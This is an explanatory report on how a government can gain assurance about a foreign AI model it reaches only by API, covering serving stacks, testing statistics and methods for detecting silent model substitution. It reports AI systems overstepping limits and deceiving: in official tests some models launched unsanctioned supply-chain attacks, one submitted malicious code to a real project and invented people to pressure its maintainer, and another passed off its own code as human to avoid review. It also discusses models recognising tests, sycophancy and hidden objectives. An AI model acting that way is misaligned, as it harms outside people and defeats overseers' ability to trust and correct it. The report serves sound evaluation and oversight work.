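# What assurance a government can get about a foreign AI model it reaches only by API

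## What does a government see when it uses a foreign model through an API?

Many governments now use large AI models that they neither build nor host. A company in another country (the provider) trains the model, runs it on its own servers, and changes it when it sees fit. The provider sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's computer send requests over the internet and receive answers. The customer here is the buying government, and the state whose law binds the provider is the home government. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, whose values are set during training, and the buying government never receives them.

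A government would like assurance, meaning justified confidence in a stated claim, based on evidence that someone other than the claimant can check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public information rarely supports such confidence, because it seldom gives the precise conditions of a test and outsiders cannot tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. Two properties matter most here, and a model can have one without the other. Alignment is whether a model pursues the goals its users and developers legitimately intend, including when nobody is watching. Behaviour stability is whether the same service still responds to the same requests as it did when someone tested it. An update can change a model's behaviour, including how well aligned it is.

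### How far governments depend on foreign models

The available figures measure this dependence only indirectly. ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) bases the figure in its title on a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. The survey covers AI use in general, including American officials' use of American products. On the supply side, *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) observes that a few firms in the United States and China make the most capable models, and that the two countries control about 90% of the computing power for developing and running them. It calls every other country, to varying degrees, a dependent state.

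Governments are trying to depend less on foreign models. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts 184 government-backed projects for AI self-reliance in 67 countries. But most of the model projects that disclose their starting point adapt foreign models with downloadable weights. Three-fifths of those foreign base models are American, and projects in six countries use Chinese ones. In CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, Meta's Llama accounts for 14 of 25 disclosed base models. About 40% of model projects train from scratch, and all of these lag far behind the frontier.

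A government that downloads a model's weights can keep a fixed copy, which avoids much of the problem of using an API, though the copy still contains whatever the original training put into the model. Governments cannot download the strongest closed models. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) found 18 national partnerships under way in OpenAI for Countries, a programme that adapts the company's models to local needs and often hosts them locally. Partner countries cannot inspect or modify the underlying systems.

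### One request, there and back

A ministry's procurement office might send a tender document to a foreign model and ask for the document's weak points. The request passes through the serving stack, which sits between the API and the model's weights and consists of account checks, hidden instructions, filters, routing between models, tools and settings. Anthropic and OpenAI, two US providers, describe parts of their stacks in public guides. Other providers' stacks may differ.

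The provider's servers first check the account that sent the request. OpenAI warns developers that it may temporarily revoke access to some models when an organisation's traffic looks like suspicious cybersecurity activity. The ministry would then get an error code instead of an answer. For its coding product Codex, OpenAI also describes extra checks that apply to an account, depend on its recent usage and expire after a time. The same request can therefore be treated differently depending on the account's recent activity, so tests from a new account may not show how the service will treat a busy one.

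Next the stack assembles the text the model will read. The ministry supplies its own standing instructions, and the provider can add others that the ministry does not see. These instructions can change how the model behaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, records some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic addressed these largely by updating the standing instructions on its chat site, and deferred the fix in training to later models.

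Filters then look for forbidden topics. Anthropic tells users that these cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a passage about malware in the tender document could trigger a block even if the official's question would not. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal comes back as an ordinary successful response with a marker and, usually, a policy area such as "cyber" or "bio". Providers also change these filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* announced a new one that flags harmless coding requests more often. A ministry that used the model for coding would have received a different service, even if the model's weights had not changed.

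A provider may send a flagged request to a different model. Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that its safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. API customers have to switch this fallback on. They can name up to three substitute models or let Anthropic choose one based on the type of refusal. Anthropic does not publish the routing rules it uses for each model in that case. Later turns of the conversation can go straight to the substitute for about an hour. Anthropic names the model that answered and lists each attempt in the response. But this kind of notice depends on the provider's software. When OpenAI rerouted some requests meant for GPT-5.3-Codex, notices appeared first in an alpha version of one tool and were due in other clients within days, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*.

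Finally, the stack processes the model's answer, and a filter can stop the text partway through. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic offers customers a summary of that reasoning but refuses requests to reproduce the original.

A government using a foreign model through an API can observe the answer's text, how long it took, the model's name, the reason the answer ended, the number of tokens (word fragments) billed, and any record of refusals and fallbacks. It can store this information and compare it from day to day. It cannot observe the weights, the provider's added instructions, the filters' thresholds, the settings, the full reasoning, or how the provider treats other customers. Apart from the text and timing, everything it observes, including the label that names the model, is the provider's own account of what happened on its servers.

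A case from June 2026 illustrates this gap. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a safeguard against requests that would help to build rival frontier models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that this safeguard, unlike the filters for biology and cybersecurity, weakened the answer without telling the user. According to the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced but Willison (2026) preserved, the safeguard would work by prompt modification (changing the request's text before the model reads it), steering vectors (pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction) or a light form of fine-tuning (retraining that adjusts only a small set of weights). Fable would not fall back to a different model. After protests, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, and it is now one of the named refusal categories.

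The company itself had disclosed the practice in a 319-page document, which is how customers learned of it. The target was narrow, and Anthropic put the affected share at roughly 0.03% of traffic. A ministry that sent a thousand requests resembling the general traffic would have had about a three-in-four chance of never triggering the safeguard. If a request had triggered it, the response would still have carried the usual model name.

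### Four claims a ministry may want assured

The simplest claim is about which model is answering, but even this can be ambiguous. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards, so "the same model" may mean the same weights or the same configuration. A ministry buys a system, which *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes from a model. The model is the product of training, and the system is what results when someone adds filters, data and an interface.

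Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks, because the model, the surrounding software and the users' behaviour all change. A ministry that tested a model in March therefore needs some reason to think the result still holds in May.

Another claim is about how the model behaves in the ministry's own kind of use. Public test scores provide only limited evidence of this. Anthropic notes in the system card that output quality varies by language, so an office that drafts benefit letters in Estonian learns little from a result on English-language coding.

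The hardest claim to verify through an API is that the model has no hidden objectives, whether someone planted them or they arose by accident in training. Providers take the risk of hidden objectives seriously. Anthropic lists "Undermining decisions within major governments" among the risk pathways in its system card, though it rates the overall alignment risk as very low. Anthropic also reports significant rates of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Mythos 5 did not always mention this awareness in its written reasoning. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about objectives than about ordinary conduct, because a model with hidden objectives would have reason to behave well when tested.

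Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. Proof that the same weights answer every request would establish the model's identity and partly establish its stability, but it would not reduce uncertainty about its objectives.

### What different kinds of access reveal

How much a tester can establish about a model depends on the access the provider gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of access using terms from software testing. It adds a fourth, "outside-the-box" access, which concerns the provider's records and can accompany any of the other three.

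| Access | What the tester gets | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to requests of the tester's choice | How the whole service, filters included, responds to the requests tried |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as word probabilities | How strongly the model leaned towards an answer; weaknesses that text alone hides |
| White-box | Weights and internal activity, with the ability to retrain | Dormant abilities, rare failures, and some of the mechanisms behind a behaviour |
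| Outside-the-box | Documentation, code, training data, deployment details, internal test results | How the provider built and tested the model, and where a fault may have come from |

An ordinary API customer has black-box access, meaning it can send requests and read the responses, plus a little documentation such as system cards. Casper and colleagues think this is too little for a rigorous audit. A tester can try only a small fraction of the possible requests, so the result depends on which ones the tester thought of. The tester also can't study the model and its filters separately, so they may not be able to tell whether a refusal comes from the model's training or from a filter that the provider could remove at any time.

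*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the required minimum, because it yields concrete evidence about how the specific system under audit behaves in practice. For a ministry that mostly cares about its own letters and summaries, this is an advantage over studying the weights alone in a laboratory. The advantage holds only if the provider treats the tester's requests like everyone else's, which the account-level checks show is an assumption.

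Researchers draw the boundaries between the levels differently. Casper and colleagues count the ability to retrain a model as white-box access, while Hurel and colleagues, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI, put fine-tuning at their grey-box level. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which a tester can run any analysis on the model through the provider's machines but cannot copy the weights. This arrangement matters for a foreign government because few providers would give the weights to another state.

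### What "foreign" adds

Governments often buy from secretive suppliers. When the supplier is domestic, the state can question staff under oath, search premises, seize records or pass a new law. It has none of these powers over a provider's engineers, servers and files abroad unless the provider's home government chooses to help. The distinction between domestic and foreign suppliers is not always clear. Anthropic Ireland, Limited is the formal provider of Anthropic's models in the European Economic Area, which gives European regulators a company to address but does not guarantee access to what is on American servers.

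A provider's legal obligations to its home government come before its commitments to a foreign customer. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026) explains that under the CLOUD Act, US authorities can compel a provider under US jurisdiction to disclose records in its possession, custody or control, wherever it stores them. Customers who hold their own encryption keys limit what the provider can produce. This protects stored files better than it protects requests to a model, because the model normally has to read a request in order to answer it.

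Local data centres marketed as "sovereign" change less than the label suggests. Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, and Meinhardt and colleagues read such promises as an admission that the exposure to US jurisdiction remains. Clouds run by a local operator, such as the French ventures S3NS and Bleu, do more to cut the legal tie. But they change who runs the machines and who can demand the data, and a government that buys the service may still know nothing about the objectives of a closed model running on those machines.

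The United States has the same worry about its adversaries' models. Hurel and colleagues note that the mandate of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the official US model tester, includes looking for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only on a particular trigger.

### Who might be at the other end

What counts as good evidence depends on whether the provider is honest, is free to speak, and understands its own model. Five cases cover most of what a buying government has to consider, and the answers it gets through the API may look alike in all of them.

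- An honest provider makes mistakes. It reports what it knows, but its engineers miss a regression, or a new filter blocks harmless work. Complaints and outside tests are useful here, because the provider wants to find the fault.
- A provider cuts corners. It tests less than its customers suppose, or ships a change without notice. Earlier in 2026, Goldman reports, developers complained that Anthropic had quietly rolled out changes to its Claude Code tool that degraded its performance. Whatever the reasons in that instance, a customer outside the company could not readily tell an oversight from an economy.
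- A provider deceives. It knowingly makes false statements and arranges the evidence to fit. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's output on those cases and leave the underlying flaw in place. Against such a provider, the model name and the fallback record in a response are worth nothing.
- A home government compels the provider. The company may be honest by inclination and under orders not to speak. The order might concern records, or the supply itself, as when Woodward and Rogoyski describe Anthropic disabling two models worldwide after a US export directive in June 2026. An order to alter the model's answers would be harder to notice.
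- The model deceives its provider. Everyone at the company tells the truth as they understand it, and the assurance is still false. Anthropic's system card contains a small instance of the behaviour involved, in which Claude tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. Anthropic caught that one. Neither a contract nor an interview with the staff would help a buying government with a case that the company had missed.

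## What can tests through the API show about a model's behaviour?

A government can gather one kind of evidence about a foreign model without the provider's help, by opening an account, sending requests and counting how often the answers are bad.

### From a scenario to a failure rate

The tester first defines what counts as a failure. For the ministry that sends tender documents abroad, it might be a summary that omits a condition that would disqualify a bidder. The tester then writes scenarios in which that failure could happen and runs each one several times, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. A grader marks every answer. The grader can be a short program if there is one right answer. For longer work, it is often a second language model that follows written criteria, and people check some of its marks. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by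 the number of runs.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the official British model tester, used this method on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model would attack outsiders when it got stuck on a hard hacking exercise. A supply-chain attack reaches its targets by planting malicious code in software they rely on. The researchers had a model write 100 scenarios. In each, the instructions list the networks that Astra may attack, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to be open by accident. A second model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, simulated the computer systems and invented a plausible reply to each of Astra's commands, so nothing reached a real system. Each scenario ran five times, for up to 200 turns each time.

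AI judges then graded the runs, using criteria that the researchers had checked against human review. Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of runs. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives a rate of 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never tried to do so, but it was tested on a smaller set of scenarios.

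The 29.2% figure depends on each choice in this design. Many runs stalled while Astra was trying to open a fake account, and some would probably have gone further with a larger budget, so in that respect the figure is too low. But the researchers also told the model that wrote the scenarios which kinds of situation tend to provoke the behaviour, and this pushes the figure up. A ministry that uses Astra to draft letters therefore cannot treat 29.2% as an estimate of its own risk.

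### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a ministry runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The ministry can rule out every p for which that chance is below 5%. The largest p it can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

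| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures this allows in ten million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

The last row requires three times as many tests as there are real requests. These figures are upper bounds, and the true failure rate may be zero. But a practical number of tests can easily miss rare failures. If a model fails once in 100,000 requests, 10,000 tests have about a 90% chance of finding nothing, while ten million real requests would produce about 100 failures.

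The rule also helps in interpreting published results of zero. If the smaller set for GPT-5.5 had held 50 runs, a result of zero would still have been consistent with a true rate of about 6%, which is roughly what Sol scored. UK AISI also tested whether Claude models continue sabotage already under way. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3%, and Opus 4.7 never. The institute advised caution about these results, partly because the tests covered only some kinds of misbehaviour.

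Providers can search for rare failures on a scale that no outside tester reaches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts from the company's own testing and training. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four known cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems, and no others as serious. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four. By comparison, UK AISI scanned around 40,000 of its past transcripts after an incident of its own, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's larger search is better evidence about rare failures, but a buying government has to trust the company's account of it.

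The 3/n bound depends on three assumptions, and each can fail badly.

Margins of error and upper bounds are usually calculated as if every test were independent. Astra's 500 or so runs came from 100 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results. If all the runs were independent, the margin of error on 29.2% would be about 4 percentage points. If every run of a scenario had the same result, the margin would be about 9 points, because repeat runs would add no information. The true margin is between the two. The effect can be larger when a model has no failures. For example, 10,000 tests made up of 500 scenarios in twenty wordings each might support an upper bound on the failure rate of only 0.6%, or 60,000 failures in ten million. The US standards agency NIST argues in AI 800-3 that evaluators should adopt an explicit statistical model when they analyse results, which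 would at least make such assumptions visible.

The bound assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. False alarms also add work, since a 1% false-alarm rate over 10,000 tests produces about 100 flags that a person must check.

The tests also have to resemble real use, which is the hardest assumption to satisfy. If 1% of a ministry's ten million requests were scanned letters in a minority language, and the model got one in ten of these wrong, the letters would produce 10,000 failures. Testers who included no such letters could run 10,000 tests without a failure and report a ceiling of 3,000 failures in ten million requests. Running more tests without the letters would only make them more confident in the wrong figure.

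### What official testers found in closed American models

The other Astra results show how much the attack rate depends on the test conditions. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks and added one line to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Without that line, in the same scenarios, Astra asked at least once for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The test always sent an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs Astra treated the reply as permission. An operator who answered "no" might well have seen fewer attacks. The researchers also think that Astra sometimes recognised that it was in a simulation, and that this may have driven some of its behaviour.

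OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol in UK AISI's test. Both claims can be right, because OpenAI's judgement covers a suite of alignment tests, while UK AISI measured one serious failure in one kind of setting. A ministry choosing between the two models would need to know which results bear on its own work, and it could not learn that from an overall alignment score.

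Two months earlier, models in another UK AISI test had acted against real people, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges (simulated corporate networks for hacking exercises). It ran seven models 122 times in all, with the internet open and the providers' cyber classifiers (filters for hacking requests) switched off. In ten runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

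Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs, or about 21%. This figure can't be treated as a rate with an ordinary margin of error, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible by legitimate means. The incident proves that the behaviour can happen outside a simulation, but it is weak evidence of how often it does.

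In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the attack with simulated tools. They started from the running summary that replaces the full history of a long task, as it stood just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, and added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

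After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually gave the right answer to the questions, but after 16 it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 31%. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers suspect that the exception, Opus 5.5, did better partly because it more often noticed that it might be in a test. The gap between the models' answers and their behaviour also depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

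A ministry that asks a model whether it would leak a document learns only how the model answers that question. To learn what the model does with documents, the ministry has to give it some, along with tools and a reason to misuse them. Long tasks like this cost more to run than questions, so outside testers may rely too heavily on questions.

### What official testers found in Chinese models

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a foreign tester can run the model on its own machines. CAISI has evaluated a series of these models. Its 2025 report on DeepSeek found that the company's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in its task, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). It also found that DeepSeek models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives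 more often, with four times as many inaccurate and misleading responses. These ratios don't measure how common either failure is.

CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the outcome of its tests. NIST, which houses CAISI, announced the DeepSeek report with a statement from the US Commerce Secretary that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That does not make the measurements wrong, and CAISI later took the useful precaution of committing in advance to the benchmarks (standard collections of test questions) for its spring 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so that it could not choose them by their results. It found the model about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own choice of tests implied about two months. Some of CAISI's tests were private, which made it harder for a developer to prepare for them.

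CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud servers under its own control, and did the same with GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers downloaded the weights and chose a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users. They reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to rule out mistakes in their own set-up. They sent nothing to Z.ai's API, and they warn that tests through it might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. A ministry that buys GLM-5.2 from Z.ai as a hosted service therefore cannot assume that CAISI's findings apply to that service.

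Those findings were mixed. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ordinary office work and hid hijacking instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded against it, although attacks that CAISI developed automatically against each model were more successful. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten longer tasks that required it to build working attacks. Like Mythos 5, it looked safer on short questions than on long tasks.

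UK AISI and CAISI's joint test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came closer to a buying government's position. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, first appeared on 23 July 2026, a few days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. It does not explain how the testers reached the model, but says that the hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. The testers estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate has a wider margin of error than those for other models. They could still establish that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. UK AISI planned to compare Kimi K3 with other open models on its broader set of tests once the weights were public (quoted in Import AI, 2026).

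### The configuration gap

Official testers often examine a different system from the one that ministries use.

| Model under test | How the tester reached it | Filters during the test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | An OpenAI endpoint that exposed the model's full reasoning | Cyber classifiers off |
| Mythos 5, July incident | Access as a trusted testing partner | Cyber classifiers off |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 | The tester's own cloud servers | None added to the model |
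| American models in the GLM-5.2 comparison | Cloud APIs | Off for capability tests, on for security and safeguard tests |

Testers have good reason to switch filters off, because otherwise they cannot tell whether the model behaved well or a filter blocked its bad output. But the results then describe the model's tendencies and don't show what a customer would experience. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) warns that its results do not reflect performance in public deployment, where safeguards are on. Souly and colleagues expect that OpenAI's filters would have blocked much of what they saw Astra do.

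For hacking, then, tests with the filters off probably overstate the danger to an ordinary customer. That reasoning does not apply to failures the filters are not designed to catch. A cyber classifier, for example, would not stop a slanted summary of a tender. Filters also block legitimate work, and a test without them cannot measure how often. The last row of the table shows the best practice, since CAISI tested security and safeguards in the configuration the public gets.

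A ministry with an ordinary account can only test the model with the provider's filters on, so a test that finds no problems does not show what the model would do if the provider relaxed a filter.

### API scores and chatbot behaviour

Two products that carry the same model's name can also behave differently. Officials often use a provider's chat website, while testers usually use the API. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, testing seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks. They asked every question five times by each route, turned off memory and other personal settings, and sent the paired requests within seconds of each other so that an update between them could not explain a difference.

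On average, answers through the API were 3.4 percentage points more accurate than answers in the chat window, and repeated runs of the same question agreed 2.1 points more often. For ChatGPT, moving from the API to the chat window lowered accuracy about as much as going back from GPT 5.4 to GPT 5.3. The gap varied with the system and the benchmark, so nobody can convert an API score into a chat score by subtracting a fixed amount.

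The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the chat window. They added publicly circulated versions of the providers' hidden instructions, and for some models they changed the randomness of the answers and the amount of reasoning. Some of these changes shifted the scores, but none reliably closed the gap. Providers do not generally reveal exactly which version of a model answers in the chat window, so some of the gap may come from different weights. Whatever the cause, a ministry whose staff use the chat window should test it directly.

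Providers' usage limits can make testing through an API slow. Wang and colleagues sent no more than 150 questions every three hours to stay within those limits. At that pace, 10,000 questions would take more than eight days.

### What a ministry can claim from its own tests

A ministry can address much of this by testing the service it actually uses. It could draw 3,000 requests at random from its April traffic, resend them in the first week of May through the same account and software, and have officials check a sample of the grader's marks. If no serious error turned up, the ministry could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in a thousand requests like April's would have gone seriously wrong that week. Random sampling matters more here than clever test design, because it weights rare kinds of request by how often they occur. The ministry should also hold back some scenarios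 until it needs them, since every test sent through the API gives the provider a copy of the question.

The claim would not cover a new use, such as letting the model send emails, which needs its own scenarios. It would not cover deliberate attacks either, because a failure rate is an average over requests, while a bidder who hides instructions in a tender document is looking for the one wording that works. CAISI's automated attacks on GLM-5.2 imitated this search by trying one candidate after another, and their useful result is how many attempts the model withstood.

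The claim also needs its date, because it describes only the service that the provider was running in the first week of May.

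## Can a government tell when the model has been changed or replaced?

The ministry's result from the first week of May still holds in June only if the service hasn't changed. Providers often change their services, on purpose or by accident, and usually keep the model's name.

### How past changes came to light

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them into impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By then, users had widely reported that the chatbot praised almost any idea (VentureBeat, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*, 2025). The name stayed "GPT-4o" throughout, and Willison (2025) noted that ChatGPT's version of the model had received five major updates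 since its launch. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that anyone who had tested GPT-4o a few days before the update could no longer tell whether the results applied.

A fault can change a service even when nobody touches the weights. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's serving systems degraded Claude's answers, and some requests went to wrongly configured servers. The bugs went undetected for weeks, according to Anthropic's postmortem, as cited in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders know from Anthropic's own disclosure that, at the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

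The safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which switched some requests to a weaker model and covertly weakened some answers, also became known through Anthropic's own disclosures in June 2026.

Cases involving xAI's chatbot Grok left more doubt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran on the social network X with altered hidden instructions. xAI blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. At the end of that year, reports that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors led to official action in Europe and the United States. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it is still unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem.

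Outsiders learned of most of these changes because users complained or the provider explained what had happened. Complaints reveal a change quickly when millions of people see the same odd behaviour. But a change in how a model summarises tenders in one language might affect only a few officials, who may each dismiss it as a one-off error. To notice such a change, a government has to measure the model's behaviour.

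### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns the problem into a standard statistical test. The tester chooses some prompts and sends each one several times to both the service and a reference, which is a copy of the model that the tester trusts. If both run the same model with the same settings, an answer from the service should resemble the reference's answers as closely as the reference's answers resemble each other.

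The test needs a number for how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both answers have the same token, and they call this similarity k. They then compute a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In words, it is the average similarity within each set of answers, added together, minus twice the average similarity between the sets:

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 × E[k(y, z)]

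Here y and y′ are two separate reference answers to a prompt, z and z′ are two separate answers from the service, and E means the average over many such pairs.

Suppose a prompt allows only "yes" or "no", and k is 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. The reference returns "yes" 80% of the time and the service 60%. Two answers from the reference match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and two from the service match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. One answer from each matches with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. If the service also returned "yes" 80% of the time, all three probabilities would be 0.68 and the MMD would be zero.

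Samples vary, so the measured distance is rarely zero even for identical models. To check whether chance explains it, the tester can pool all the answers to a prompt, split them at random into two new sets, and compute the distance again. Repeating this a thousand times shows how large the distance tends to be by chance. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the two models differ. At this 5% significance level, the test raises a false alarm on about one unchanged service in twenty. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference.

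With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect changes such as watermarks hidden in the text and quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision to save money. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass over 1,000 examples. This worked even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so a tester may be able to notice retraining without guessing its subject.

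Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a company serves a particular model) in the summer of 2024. Nine companies ran the endpoints and claimed that each served one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta had published. Eleven endpoints gave answers that did not match the output of those weights, and some differed from the original as much as a different model would have. Each set of prompts cost less than a dollar to run. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test.

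The test is weaker in other conditions. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried it on quantised versions of smaller models. Its detection rate stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the rate expected if it flagged services at random. They also trained text classifiers to tell quantised models from the originals, but these did no better than chance. Asking the models to identify themselves also helped little. The answers gave at most a model family and a developer, and a hidden instruction could usually make the answers false.

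### What newer tests can catch

Two problems have shaped the later methods. A dishonest provider can replace the model for only some requests, which makes the replacement harder to detect. Slight differences between an honest provider's settings and those of the tester's reference can also look like a replacement.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares one answer from the service with many answers from a local copy of the model, all to the same prompt. The tester scores each answer by how far down the local copy's list of likely next tokens its tokens appear, then finds where the service's answer ranks among the local ones. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to take any rank, so over many prompts the ranks spread evenly. Ranks that bunch together indicate that the models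 differ. For the same number of API calls, this test had more statistical power than the MMD test in every setting Zhu and colleagues tried. It also works with ordinary-looking prompts, which a provider would find hard to single out.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, reports that when the false-alarm threshold had to allow for all the settings an honest provider might choose, neither the rank-based test nor the MMD test could catch a provider that replaced 10% of answers, using 200 requests. The paper's own test scores how unlikely each answer would be under the claimed model and corrects for any shift that affects all the answers together, which ordinary settings tend to cause. It then counts the answers that are still very unlikely, because a substitute model tends to produce a few of these.

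With 200 requests, this method caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with a median of 99%. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. In one setting, it never caught the substitution, even with twice as many requests. The substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its own developer. This gap is important because a provider under pressure might well fall back on an older release.

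*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies models using questions at the edge of their knowledge. A model asked for an obscure number will often give the same wrong answer every time, while another model gives a different one. The tester collects such questions through the maker's official API, keeps those with stable answers, and then measures how often the official service's new answers differ from the stored ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, they differed 4.3% of the time. If a reseller's answers differ significantly more often, it is probably serving something else.

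In trials on 16 commercial models, KBF caught all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price tier, and it raised no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged models. By the arithmetic used earlier for clean records, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17% after 16 clean checks. Another 28 clean checks in September 2026 lower that limit to about 7%. Partial substitution was harder to catch. Depending on the pair of models, a reseller had to replace between 15% and 55% of requests for two rounds of questions to detect it 95% of the time. Fang and colleagues also tested 28 endpoints at six resellers and flagged seven, six of which were sold as Claude models. The flags show a mismatch with the official service but do not establish its cause.

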